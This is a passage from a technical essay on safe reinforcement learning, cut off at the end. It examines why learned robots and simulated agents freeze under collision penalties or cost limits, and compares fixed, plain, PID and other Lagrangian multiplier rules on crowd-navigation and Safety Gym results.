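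Under this reward, a robot waiting in a clear spot loses points only for the time it takes. Suppose the time deduction reaches 0.5 at a limit of 30 seconds. Waiting five seconds then loses about 0.08 points, while a collision loses up to 1.25, counting the lost goal reward. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a collision by about 7 percentage points. A robot that always expects a better gap in five seconds will wait until the episode ends.

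Yet the penalty itself is mild. If we ignore time, never trying is the best policy only when more than 80% of attempts would end in a collision. Other published rewards set the collision penalty equal to the goal reward, which lowers that threshold to 50%. *CrowdMove* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used 15 points for each, and *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used 20. A robot that gives up under such rewards probably overestimates the risk of collision, unless the crowd really is that dangerous.

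In experiments, learned navigators do freeze, but they can freeze less often with better information. In the DenseCAvoid tests, a robot with only a depth camera froze in 53% of trials when the obstacle was 1 to 1.5 metres away. Adding a laser scanner reduced this to 33%, and adding predictions of where pedestrians would go reduced it to 5%. Within a metre, all three versions froze every time. Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, found a milder form of overcaution. Without an estimate of collision risk, their robot still reached its goal, but much more slowly, because it tried to detour around the obstacles altogether.

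There is less evidence that heavy collision penalties cause freezing in crowds. Zhang and colleagues say that they can, but every version of their robot had the same collision penalty. The version trained on the basic reward alone reached its goal without a collision in 95.8% of runs with 11 people and 79.6% with 21, so the penalty had not stopped it from heading for the goal. None of these crowd experiments varied only the penalty. The button-pressing experiment described earlier raised the penalties and produced inaction, but it involved no people.

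### Steering clear and asking people to move

Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, try to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Track the people in front of the robot and predict where each will be a moment later.
2. Select those who are getting closer to the robot.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains their predicted positions. This is the potential freezing zone.
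4. If the robot is about to enter the zone and come too close to the nearest of these people, turn it by the smallest angle that avoids the zone or passes behind that person.

Above 1 person per square metre, Frozone hands control to an existing learned policy by Long and colleagues.

In the hardest test, a simulated pedestrian started 3 metres away, walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. Long and colleagues' policy on its own, DenseCAvoid and a standard planner froze in every trial, meaning they were stuck or oscillated for more than 10 seconds. When the pedestrian started 4 metres away, they froze in 81% to 100% of trials. Frozone never froze at either distance. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached the goal in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% for the learned policy alone.

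The freezing rates come from trials with a single pedestrian, where the robot had free floor to turn into. The trials show that turning early helps, but they didn't include the dense crowds that concerned Trautman and Krause. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

The L2B robot can beep to prompt that cooperation. It loses points for beeping when people are within range, and more points the closer they are, which discourages constant beeping. Nishimura and Yonetani compared L2B with SARL, an earlier learned navigator that can't beep, in simulated crowds of 5 to 20 people.

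| People | Method | Reached goal | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | L2B | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | SARL | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | L2B | 90.4% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | SARL | 92.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 15 | L2B | 88.0% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | SARL | 77.8% | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| 20 | L2B | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | SARL | 70.0% | 18.4% | 11.6% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts. It halved collisions in the largest crowd but nearly doubled them with 10 or 15 people. The simulated people were programmed to turn away from the beep, but real people may do the opposite. When Fan and colleagues ran their robot in public places, many people were curious and deliberately blocked its way.

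### Why a new penalty may not correct a wrong model

Suppose a robot meets a couple who will step apart for it, so the true risk of a collision is 2%. It also meets a man looking at his phone who won't step aside, so the risk is 90%. A planner that ignores cooperation predicts 90% in both cases. If reaching the goal is worth 10 points, the robot moves only if the collision penalty is below about 1.1, and then it drives at the man too. With any higher penalty, it waits in both cases. No penalty makes the robot proceed towards the couple but wait for the man, because the planner predicts the same risk for both.

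Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that a learner doesn't need an explicit model of cooperation. If simulated people make room when the robot approaches, moving forward leads to higher returns, and training will reinforce it. Fan and colleagues trained up to 58 simulated robots together on one shared policy, so that each learned among others that were also trying to avoid collisions. They then ran the policy on a real robot in a canteen, a food market and a street. They report that it always avoided pedestrians, but give no freezing rate. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, by Fan, Cheng and colleagues, later proposed a further method for robots that freeze or lose track of their position. Long and colleagues' policy, which froze in every head-on trial in the comparison with Frozone, also came from research on groups of robots. Behavior that works among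 cooperative robots may fail when a person stops and stands still.

In some simulators, a robot cannot discover that people cooperate. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses one in which 20 simulated people avoid each other but do not react to the robot. This has the advantage of preventing the robot from learning to barge through and rely on others to move aside. But it also makes the planner's mistaken assumption that people's paths are independent of the robot's actions true during training. A policy could learn this correctly and then be too cautious among real people.

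### When a stopped robot is a hazard

A robot that rarely times out may still move unsafely, so several recent studies report timeouts and collisions separately. *HiCrowd* (2026) also measures the share of time steps at which the robot's speed reaches zero, which detects robots that freeze for a while but still arrive in time.

In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled service robot and tested it in 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes. The robot timed out in 0.3% of episodes with five pedestrians and 0.4% with ten, while collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% to 17.4%.

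The robot earned 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for a collision or a timeout. Malmir and colleagues think the timeout penalty and the rewards for moving forward explain why it rarely waited. The rewards for movement probably mattered more. With their discount factor of 0.995 and 60 steps per second, the penalty for a timeout 20 seconds away shrinks to about 0.1 points, while driving towards the goal at full speed earns more than 1.5 points every second.

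These rewards did not prevent every kind of inaction. The researchers trained eight more policies, and six of them stood still when the room was empty, although all eight drove normally with at least one pedestrian present. Neither collision avoidance nor a wrong model of people readily explains freezing in an empty room.

Malmir and colleagues also tried making the robot stop whenever a collision seemed close. The rule halted its forward motion if the estimated time to a collision fell below a threshold. With ten pedestrians, the results were:

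| Stop when a collision is closer than | Reached goal | Hit a pedestrian | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 second | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping at the last moment helped slightly, but stopping earlier made collisions more common because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Even without the stopping rule, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38% of its collisions with pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians steer around a robot that is nearby and in front of them, but they never slow down for it.

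Real people would usually yield to the robot, and Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer failure around real people. A stopped robot is more dangerous where people can't see it or have no room to go around it. Before testing with real people, they want to set an explicit limit on collisions and train the robot among simulated pedestrians who yield more realistically.

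## Is doing nothing the best policy or a trap?

When a robot has learned to stand still, its designer needs to know whether any other policy would have scored better. If standing still scores highest under the penalty or limit, the designer has to change the objective. If a better policy exists under the same penalty or limit, the objective may be fine and the training needs fixing. A designer who misdiagnoses the problem and lowers a correctly set penalty ends up with a less safe robot.

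One policy that stays within the limit and earns more than standing still is enough to prove that an agent was trapped. Proving that standing still is best is much harder because it requires ruling out every other policy, which is feasible on a small grid but not for a robot controlled by a neural network.

### What a tighter limit takes away

The slope of the Pareto frontier shows how much return even the best policy loses as the limit tightens. In the room example, a robot allowed 0.4 collisions per episode takes the direct route and earns 3.6 points. If the limit drops to 0.3, it has to take the detour in a third of its episodes and earns 3.1 points. That is a loss of 0.5 points for 0.1 fewer collisions, or a slope of 5 points per collision. As the limit drops from 0.1 to 0, the robot has to replace detours with staying put, and the slope is 21 points per collision.

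These slopes equal the fixed penalties at which the best policy changes. Once the penalty passes 21, the best policy switches abruptly from the detour to staying put. By contrast, tightening a limit shrinks the best return gradually, and the robot should stay put all the time only when the limit reaches zero. Complete inaction under a limit above zero is therefore suspicious, provided that inaction incurs no cost and some other policy within the limit earns more.

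### Eight measured frontiers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured return and cost this way in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their expanded version of March 2026 covers eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite built on Safety Gym. In four tasks, the Point robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated robot with legs runs as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

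For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each and 35 million steps per run. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and drew a smoothed curve through the results. They used the curve to find the multiplier that should produce a chosen cost, then trained ten more agents with it. They did this for two cost limits per task, and at each limit they also tested two rules that adjust the multiplier during training. Across the eight tasks, this makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

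In these experiments, the multiplier λ sets the weight of lowering cost relative to raising reward in each update, not the number of points deducted per unit of cost. The program scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, then gives it a share of λ/(1 + λ). The two count equally at λ = 1, and lowering the cost gets 89% of the weight at λ = 7.95.

The frontier's shape varied by task. For driving in circles, it was steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so loosening the limit beyond 20 adds little return. For pressing buttons, the slope was roughly the same throughout. For the one-legged Hopper, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The running tasks generally had steeper slopes than the driving tasks, but mainly because return and cost are on different scales in the two groups. Spoor and colleagues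 warn that a steep slope shows that the limit is restrictive and doesn't imply that the task is hard to learn.

These are the results with fixed multipliers on the tasks where the tighter limit did the most damage:

| Task | Cost limit | λ | Return | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 25 | 4.33 | 3.79 | 14.11 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 7.95 | 0.28 | 11.39 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 0.73 | 4.96 | 28.05 |
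| PointPush1 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 11.88 |

The return fell by 93% for pressing buttons and by 82% for pushing a box. The agents kept moving rather than simply freezing, but they touched things they should have avoided and achieved very little. Their costs under the tighter limit were slightly above 10, whereas a robot parked in a clear spot touches nothing and would have a cost of zero. This evidence is a little weaker for the button task, where moving objects can run into a parked robot.

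The button result at a limit of 25 is also odd, because the chosen multiplier should have produced a cost near 25 but produced 14.11. Spoor and colleagues attribute this gap to the smoothing of the curve. The two button agents therefore differed by less than 3 in actual cost, although their limits differed by 15.

### Why a measured frontier can be too low

The tighter limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop in return. If the button robot used the policy trained for the looser limit in 71% of its episodes and stayed parked in the rest, it would average a cost of 10 and a return of 2.7, assuming parking earns nothing and causes no cost. That return is almost ten times the 0.28 it earned after training with the larger multiplier. For the box robot, using the looser policy in 36% of episodes would give a return of 1.8 instead of 0.88. Collisions with moving objects would make this mix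 somewhat worse for the button robot, and the results varied a lot between seeds, but these probably don't account for the whole gap on the button task.

The running tasks provide another check. Loosening a limit can't lower the best possible return, because every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. Yet when the program adjusted the multiplier automatically, the four-legged Ant's average returns under the two adjustment rules fell from 3,387 and 3,332 at a cost limit of 25 to 2,727 and 2,204 at a limit of 400. The returns at 400 varied widely between runs, so some runs probably failed badly. Those runs didn't find policies that agents had found under the stricter limit.

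A measured frontier shows the trade-offs that one algorithm reached in its training time. Spoor and colleagues also ran a small test with SAC on the circle task, using 15 multipliers and five seeds, and found a worse trade-off between return and cost than with PPO. A designer who had tried only SAC might have blamed the cost limit for lost return that a change of algorithm could partly recover. On the button and box tasks, agents with an adjustable multiplier even earned higher returns than agents with the fixed multiplier chosen for the same cost limit of 25.

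### Scoring a robot that does nothing

The easiest test is to write a do-nothing policy by hand and score it under the full penalty or limit. If the trained agent scores about the same, it has probably learned to do nothing. If it scores lower, it has not learned even to do nothing. If it scores higher, it has found something better than inaction, even if its return looks poor.

The script has to suit the robot or environment. Constant joint targets can keep ANYmal standing, but a robot whose network outputs torques would collapse if the script sent zeros, so its script needs a controller that keeps the robot upright. The island grid has no action for staying put, so the script there would have to move back and forth between two dry cells.

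A low cost isn't enough to show that an agent has frozen. With a fixed multiplier and a cost limit of 25, the Ant agents had an average cost of only 0.52 and an average return of −2,602. The low cost might mean that they stayed still, but comparing their return with that of a scripted motionless Ant would show whether they had frozen or learned something worse.

Sometimes the designer can work out the score for doing nothing without running a test. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which a simulated finger has to spin an object on a hinge. The finger earns up to 1 point per step for spinning and loses points in proportion to the size of its actions. A finger that never acts loses nothing, so it scores at least 0 over the episode's 1,000 steps.

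TD3, a standard algorithm, scored −80 when it trained with the full penalty from the start. During training, TD3 adds random noise to its actions to explore. The noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of 0.1, so its average size was about 0.08, which loses 80 points over 1,000 steps. The noise explains the whole score, so the network had almost certainly learned to do nothing.

### Starting from a robot that can do the task

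A designer can also take a robot that already does the task and score it under the full penalty. If it outscores the scripted do-nothing policy and stays within the limit, doing nothing is not the best policy. Further training shows whether the algorithm can keep the better policy. If the robot stops doing the task and its total score rises, the objective favours inaction, but if its score falls, the algorithm has lost a better policy.

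Working, like inaction, can be a local optimum, so a robot might keep walking even if standing still would score higher. The designer has to compare the two scores to know which is better, even when the robot keeps working.

Freitag and colleagues came close to running this test in 2024. They trained the finger on the task reward alone, then switched to the full reward, which includes the penalty on its actions. This order raised TD3's score from −80 to 561 and SAC's from −118 to 630. The switch came after about 300,000 of 2 million steps, so the agents trained mostly under the full penalty and still spun the object. Doing nothing was therefore a trap for the finger, and avoiding it did not require a lower final penalty.

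They also checked whether the gain came from the learned policy or from the data it had collected. On the finger task and two others, performance dropped substantially when they reset the networks at the switch but kept the stored experience. Deleting the experience and keeping the networks made little difference. By contrast, reset networks soon recovered in the follow-up, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026). The penalty there rose gradually over 200,000 steps after the switch, so a fresh network probably had time to relearn the task while the penalty was still small.

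The follow-up also varied the weight of the penalties on four robot-arm tasks, such as pulling a cube with a tool. Its reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × penalties,

where the penalties covered jerky motion, abrupt changes of action and effort. At w = 0.25, the arms succeeded in 62.1% of attempts when they trained on the full reward from the start, and in 97.6% when they learned the task first. The tool task shows most clearly that the usual training had missed a better policy: SAC's average reward, penalties included, was 0.00 with the full reward from the start and 0.29 with the task first.

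At w = 0.75, success was close to zero with either order. The penalties then count nine times as much relative to the task as they do at w = 0.25, so giving up may have scored better than attempting the task. But Freitag and colleagues noted in 2024 that a successful policy sometimes deteriorates after the switch, so the algorithm could also be the cause. Success rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a designer would have to save each arm's policy before the penalties rise, score it at w = 0.75 and compare it with the final policy.

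For a wheeled robot in the same study, the objective was clearly the problem. The robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal, plus smaller rewards for driving smoothly, keeping to a speed and following a planned path. In one version, a weight of 0.5 also halved the goal reward to 5 points. Freitag and colleagues found that a policy that pursued only the smaller rewards then performed better than one that also learned the task. They avoided this by keeping the goal reward at 10 points regardless of the weight.

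These experiments are better evidence about effort and smoothness than about accidents. The wheeled robot had no collision penalty because earlier tests had shown that one mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. In the Safety Gym tasks, where contacts have a cost, Mani and colleagues took a policy that CPO had trained to press buttons and continued training it to reach goals. It learned faster than a new policy did. Existing skill evidently helped under a cost limit, but the new policy had not frozen, so the experiment did not test whether a frozen agent had missed something better.

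### Changing the limit and watching the robot

Training agents under a range of penalties or limits shows where they stop attempting the task, but not why. In *SafeLife 1.0*, for example, larger penalties made agents inactive. Inaction may have become the best policy, or the agents may have learned too little.

The way the return falls is more informative. A perfect learner would stop suddenly when a penalty crosses the threshold. Under a limit, the designer can repeat the mixture calculation from the button task. This means taking an agent trained under a looser limit, letting it work in only as many episodes as the stricter limit permits, and comparing the average return with that of the agent trained under the stricter limit. If the mixture does much better, learning has failed. If it does no better, the limit may still explain the low return, although both agents could have missed a better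 policy. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at limits on both steep and flat parts of the frontier, such as 10 and 50 for pushing a box.

Records of a robot's movements and attempts can also help show whether a strict limit or a lack of skill is holding it back. Suppose two robots each succeed in 5% of episodes. The first stays parked in the remaining 95%, while the second tries every time but usually fails. The first may be limiting its attempts to meet a strict limit, as the room robot does when it stays put in half of its episodes. The second lacks skill, and a looser limit might only give it more accidents.

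### The island, the quadruped and the hand

Doing nothing was a trap for the agent that shuttled between cells on the island, because a better policy was available to it. Another agent learned to reach the goal under the same penalty. That agent also received its distance to the water, but both agents saw the whole grid, from which a network could in principle work out the distance.

In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, the ANYmal quadruped kept walking under almost the full penalties. This suggests that doing nothing was probably a trap, but walking could have been a local optimum that scored lower than standing. Standing also loses points, because the robot uses torque to hold itself up and misses its commanded speed. Scoring a standing robot and the trained walker under the final penalties would show which does better, and it would take little time in the simulator.

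It is less clear whether the hand that stopped moving under a cost limit of 0.01 had found the best policy or was trapped, because Mani and colleagues did not start training under that limit with a hand that was already competent. They rewarded the hand at every step for how closely the pen matched the target orientation, so even a motionless hand can earn some reward, and its score, rather than zero, is the right baseline.

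Suppose a motionless hand never drops the pen and earns 2,000 points per episode, while a skilled hand earns 7,000 but drops the pen in one episode in ten. Under a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand could use its skill in every tenth episode, stay still in the rest, and average 2,500 points. Never moving would be a failure of learning, but perfect learning would add only 500 points, because the limit rules out most of the 5,000 points that skill could add. To make the hand useful, the designer would have to loosen the limit or find a way to turn the pen with fewer drops.

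## Does an adjustable multiplier prevent freezing or cause it?

The multiplier λ may cause an agent to stop moving if early accidents push it too high. Supporters of limits expect λ to fall once the agent stops, so that moving becomes worthwhile again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes agents that behave unsafely while λ is small and too cautiously once it has grown large. Whether a motionless agent starts moving again depends largely on how fast λ can fall, and under the usual rule the cost limit sets that speed.

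### A penalty and a multiplier on the same tasks

Some direct evidence that a multiplier can prevent inaction comes from HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees first-person images. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists results for PPO with a cost penalty in the reward and for PPO with an adjustable multiplier. In three of the 18 combinations of task and difficulty level, the agents with the penalty earned almost no reward and incurred almost no cost, as a do-nothing policy would.

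| Task and level | Cost limit | Penalty: reward | Penalty: cost | Multiplier: reward | Multiplier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush, level 2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 28.75 | 5.72 |
| Remedy Rush, level 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.02 | 9.74 |
| Armament Burden, level 3 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 31.89 |

The agents with a multiplier stayed active but broke the limit at both levels of Remedy Rush. A smaller penalty might have kept the other agents active too. On the easiest level of another task, Precipice Plunge, the penalty worked better than the multiplier, with a reward of 237.7 against 147.2 and a cost of 0.7 against 45.0.

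### A multiplier that cannot fall

Plain dual ascent changes the multiplier λ by η(J_C − d) at each update, where η is the step size, J_C is the measured cost and d is the limit. Costs are never negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update, however safe the agent has become, but it can rise much faster when the measured cost is far above the limit.

With a limit of zero, λ can never fall. Suppose the room robot starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 2. The direct route causes 0.4 collisions per episode, so λ rises by 0.8 per update and passes 5 after seven updates. The robot switches to the detour, which still causes 0.1 collisions per episode, so λ keeps rising by 0.2 per update. After another 78 updates, λ passes 21 and the robot parks. It now causes no collisions, so λ never changes again.

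Parking is the only policy in that room that meets a limit of zero, so it is the correct solution to the problem the designer set. The rule does more harm when a safe way of doing the task exists but the agent hasn't learned it yet. On the island, an agent that follows a dry route incurs no penalty, whatever λ is, but an agent that is still learning sometimes falls into the water. Each fall raises λ, which increases the penalty for the next fall, and safe behaviour never lowers λ again.

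A limit slightly above zero helps only a little. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the step size is 0.035 and the agent averages 10 units of cost per episode early in training. λ reaches 20 after 58 updates. If the agent then stands still, λ falls by 0.0035 per update and takes about 5,700 updates to reach zero, compared with 23 when the limit is 25. With Adam, the fall can start even more slowly, because the early excesses of 9.9 keep Adam's steps small when the later shortfalls are only 0.1.

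A zero limit doesn't always make a robot freeze. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave two methods a limit of zero in their altered Safety Gym task, the robots kept hitting hazards. Touching a hazard ended the episode, so an episode's cost could hardly exceed 1. With a step size of 0.035, the plain rule would then raise λ by about 0.035 per update at most, or less than 12 over 330 updates. Training may have ended before the penalty was large enough to change the robots' behavior. In the original task, where a robot can touch hazards on many steps, a cost of 50 per episode would raise λ to 20 in 12 updates.

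### The weight left for the reward

A high λ can also slow down the learning that would get the agent moving. Stooke and colleagues point out that a large multiplier can make each change to the policy too big and destabilise training. They therefore divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ:

(∇J − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ).

The reward's share of the weight is then 1/(1 + λ), which is about 5% at λ = 20 and 1% at λ = 100.

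Suppose λ is 20 and a robot has parked so far from every obstacle that small changes to its policy wouldn't affect its cost. The true cost gradient is zero, so only the reward gives the robot a reason to move, and dividing the objective by 1 + λ shrinks the reward gradient to about a twentieth of its full size. An optimiser that rescales its steps can make up for some of this. But the algorithm only has estimates of both gradients, and an error in the cost estimate counts 20 times as much as an equal error in the reward estimate. Because the division scales the whole objective, it affects how quickly the agent reaches the best policy but not which policy is best.

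### Why λ peaks too late

Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. Let x be the policy's weights, f the negative of the return and g the cost minus the limit. In continuous time, the weights and the multiplier change as

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg,

where a dot means the rate of change and α is the multiplier's step size. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

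ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, which means that the friction slows movement in every direction, the policy eventually settles at the limit, though it may swing past it several times first.

λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit. It peaks when the cost has just come back down to the limit. If the cost rises and falls in a regular cycle, λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind it, or 90 degrees. In a cycle of 80 updates, λ peaks 20 updates after the cost does. The penalty is therefore largest just as the agent becomes safe enough, and it pushes the cost down further. An agent is especially likely to give up on the task at this point.

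Stooke and colleagues saw this lag when Doggo, the four-legged Safety Gym robot, learned to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout training. Returns also oscillated in runs with limits from 50 to 200, so these robots regained some performance after each dip. But these limits are loose, which lets λ fall quickly.

With a stricter limit, the agent may spend much longer under a high penalty, and it may then stay still even after λ has fallen. Suppose the room robot has learned to stay at its starting point in all but one of every 1,000 episodes. With 30 episodes per batch, it will try to cross the room in about one batch out of every 33. If it doesn't reach the door on that attempt, it gets no reward for moving.

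The critic can also preserve an old penalty. In RCPO, it predicts reward with the penalty already subtracted. After λ falls, its predictions for moving still include the old penalty until it trains on new episodes of moving, which a parked robot doesn't produce. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. With separate critics, a lower λ applies immediately to what they have already learned.

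### PID control

A thermostat that responded only to the accumulated error in temperature would keep heating a room that was already warm enough. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues show that the plain rule for λ works the same way. They add two terms to make a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard design in industry. At each update it computes

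- Δ = J_C − d, the current excess,
- I ← max(0, I + Δ), the accumulated excess,
- D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the latest rise in cost,

and then sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the update is the plain rule with step size K_I.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the present cost and turns negative when the cost is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, K_P is 0.25, K_I is 0.01, K_D is zero and the integral I has reached 500. If the robot incurs a cost of 65, I rises to 540 and λ is 10 + 5.4 = 15.4. If the robot then stops moving and incurs no cost, the proportional term becomes −6.25 and the integral term 5.15. Their sum is negative, so λ drops to zero immediately. Without the proportional term, λ would be 5.15 and would need another 21 updates to reach zero.

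The derivative term, K_D D, raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. This can prevent an overshoot, but it could also discourage a robot that has just started moving again from continuing. If the robot's cost rises from 0 to 10 and K_D is 1, the term adds 10 to λ, even though the cost is below the limit of 25.

PID control doesn't solve the problem of a zero limit. With that limit, a motionless robot has an excess of zero, so the proportional term is zero rather than negative, and the accumulated excess I stays constant. With the gains above, λ would drop from 15.4 to 5.4 when the robot stopped, and then stay at 5.4.

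In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and reduced total violations on four Safety Gym tasks, over a wide range of K_I values. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations but lowered returns. On Doggo's button task, a K_I of 0.1 made the cost's share of the weight swing between its extremes, so the agent learned little about the reward on many updates. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady and returns were high. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task. Doggo's limits were between 50 and 200, so these results provide little evidence about limits near zero.

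### Fixed, plain and PID multipliers compared

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the expanded version of the study that measured the eight frontiers. It compares a fixed multiplier, the plain rule and PID on eight tasks with two cost limits each. Average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 settings with the fixed multiplier, four with the plain rule and seven with PID. Among the methods that met the limit, the plain rule had the highest return in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, all three exceeded the limit.

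The clearest differences came from the navigation tasks with a limit of 10:

| Task | Fixed: return | Fixed: cost | Plain: return | Plain: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in circles | 43.42 | 3.91 | 42.43 | 9.61 | 41.30 | 4.10 |
| Reaching goals | 5.80 | 8.49 | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.34 | 27.47 |
| Pressing buttons | 0.28 | 11.39 | 0.47 | 7.78 | 3.83 | 15.56 |
| Pushing a box | 0.88 | 11.88 | 0.59 | 8.88 | 1.98 | 10.68 |

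The PID controller earned a high return for reaching goals, but its cost was almost three times the limit. Its gains were probably too low. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, so a cost 17 above the limit would add only 0.0017 to the integral term per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates of a run. The plain rule's step size was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. Spoor and colleagues tested only this one set of gains, so a PID controller with higher gains might do better.

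The table also gives evidence on whether adjusting λ makes agents passive. On the last three tasks, the plain rule's returns were very low, but a fixed multiplier did about as badly at similar costs, so the adjustment can't be the main cause. The robots weren't simply standing still either, since their costs were close to the limit.

The adjustable multipliers did far better than the fixed one for the Ant with a limit of 25, where only the fixed multiplier led to a negative average return. The adjustable multipliers started at 1, which may have given the Ant time to learn to run before the penalty reached its final strength.

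Other results for PID vary widely. Belouadah and colleagues found that it earned less reward than the plain rule on all four of their navigation tasks. When the Point robot had to reach goals, PID's return was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the plain rule. PID's cost there was 25.1, about equal to the limit, so the robot was again active without achieving much. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work to support their view that PID often fails to beat the plain rule in practice. But PID earned more reward than the plain rule in all 18 HASARD settings, which suggests that whether PID does better depends on the task and the gains.

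### A limit that tightens gradually

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control. Their rule compares the cost with a moving target r(t) that starts at the agent's initial cost J₀ and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost is steady at first, the target is

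r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With an initial cost of 60, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 39 after 20 updates and 26 after 50. A beginner therefore faces a small penalty at first, much as it would under a penalty schedule. The rule also estimates how far noise and changes in the policy are shifting the cost, and corrects λ for this.

With PPO on RacecarGoal, a driving task, the cost was over the limit for 81% of training under the plain rule, 72% under PID and 47% under the new rule. Much of the gain came from the moving target. In a separate test on the same task, removing it raised the share of training spent over the limit from 33% to 65%.

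An agent could also reduce its violations by doing less, so its reward matters too. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the rule with PPO lowered the average cost from 22.4 under PID to 16.8, while the final reward went from 30.1 to 29.4. With TRPO, the reward rose from 28.7 to 36.3, so the drop in violations on Swimmer did not come from inaction. With a zero limit, however, the rule's accumulated term also stops changing once the target reaches zero and the agent stands still.

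### A penalty that disappears inside the limit

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the plain rule but adds a temporary penalty while the cost is too high. The total multiplier is

λ + αw × max(0, J_C − d), where w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε).

The designer sets α between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit and α is 0.3. If ‖∇g‖² is 4, the extra penalty is 0.75. If it is 100, the extra penalty is 0.03, because a small correction is then enough. The extra penalty reduces the correction needed from λ, and it vanishes as soon as the cost meets the limit.

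CSPO recovered from violations faster than the plain rule on all nine tasks in the study. When the Point robot had to reach goals, CSPO recovered in an average of 3.1 rounds of training, compared with 7.1 for the plain rule, and its final return was 23.8 rather than 21.8. But PID did better with the running robot HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,798 compared with 2,008 for CSPO, and both methods stayed within the limit.

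Belouadah and colleagues also varied the starting value of λ. With CSPO, values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final returns, but starting at 0.1 led to lower returns and costs well below the limit. The plain rule was more sensitive to the starting value. High values often made its policies too cautious, and low ones could lead to long periods of violations.

This is the most direct evidence here that a multiplier can make an agent too cautious, but the multiplier itself may not explain why the caution lasted. With their step size of 0.035, a cost 10 below the limit would reduce a multiplier of 0.1 to zero in one update, or in about three with Adam. The early penalty may have changed what the policy learned, or the runs may have differed by chance.

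### A multiplier without a memory

Structural Dual Adaptation, the method of Yu and colleagues, calculates λ afresh from each batch of episodes. For a fixed policy with an average cost c, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if c is below the limit and the highest permitted value if c is above it. A rule that followed this exactly would jump from one extreme to the other. Their method instead picks the λ that minimises

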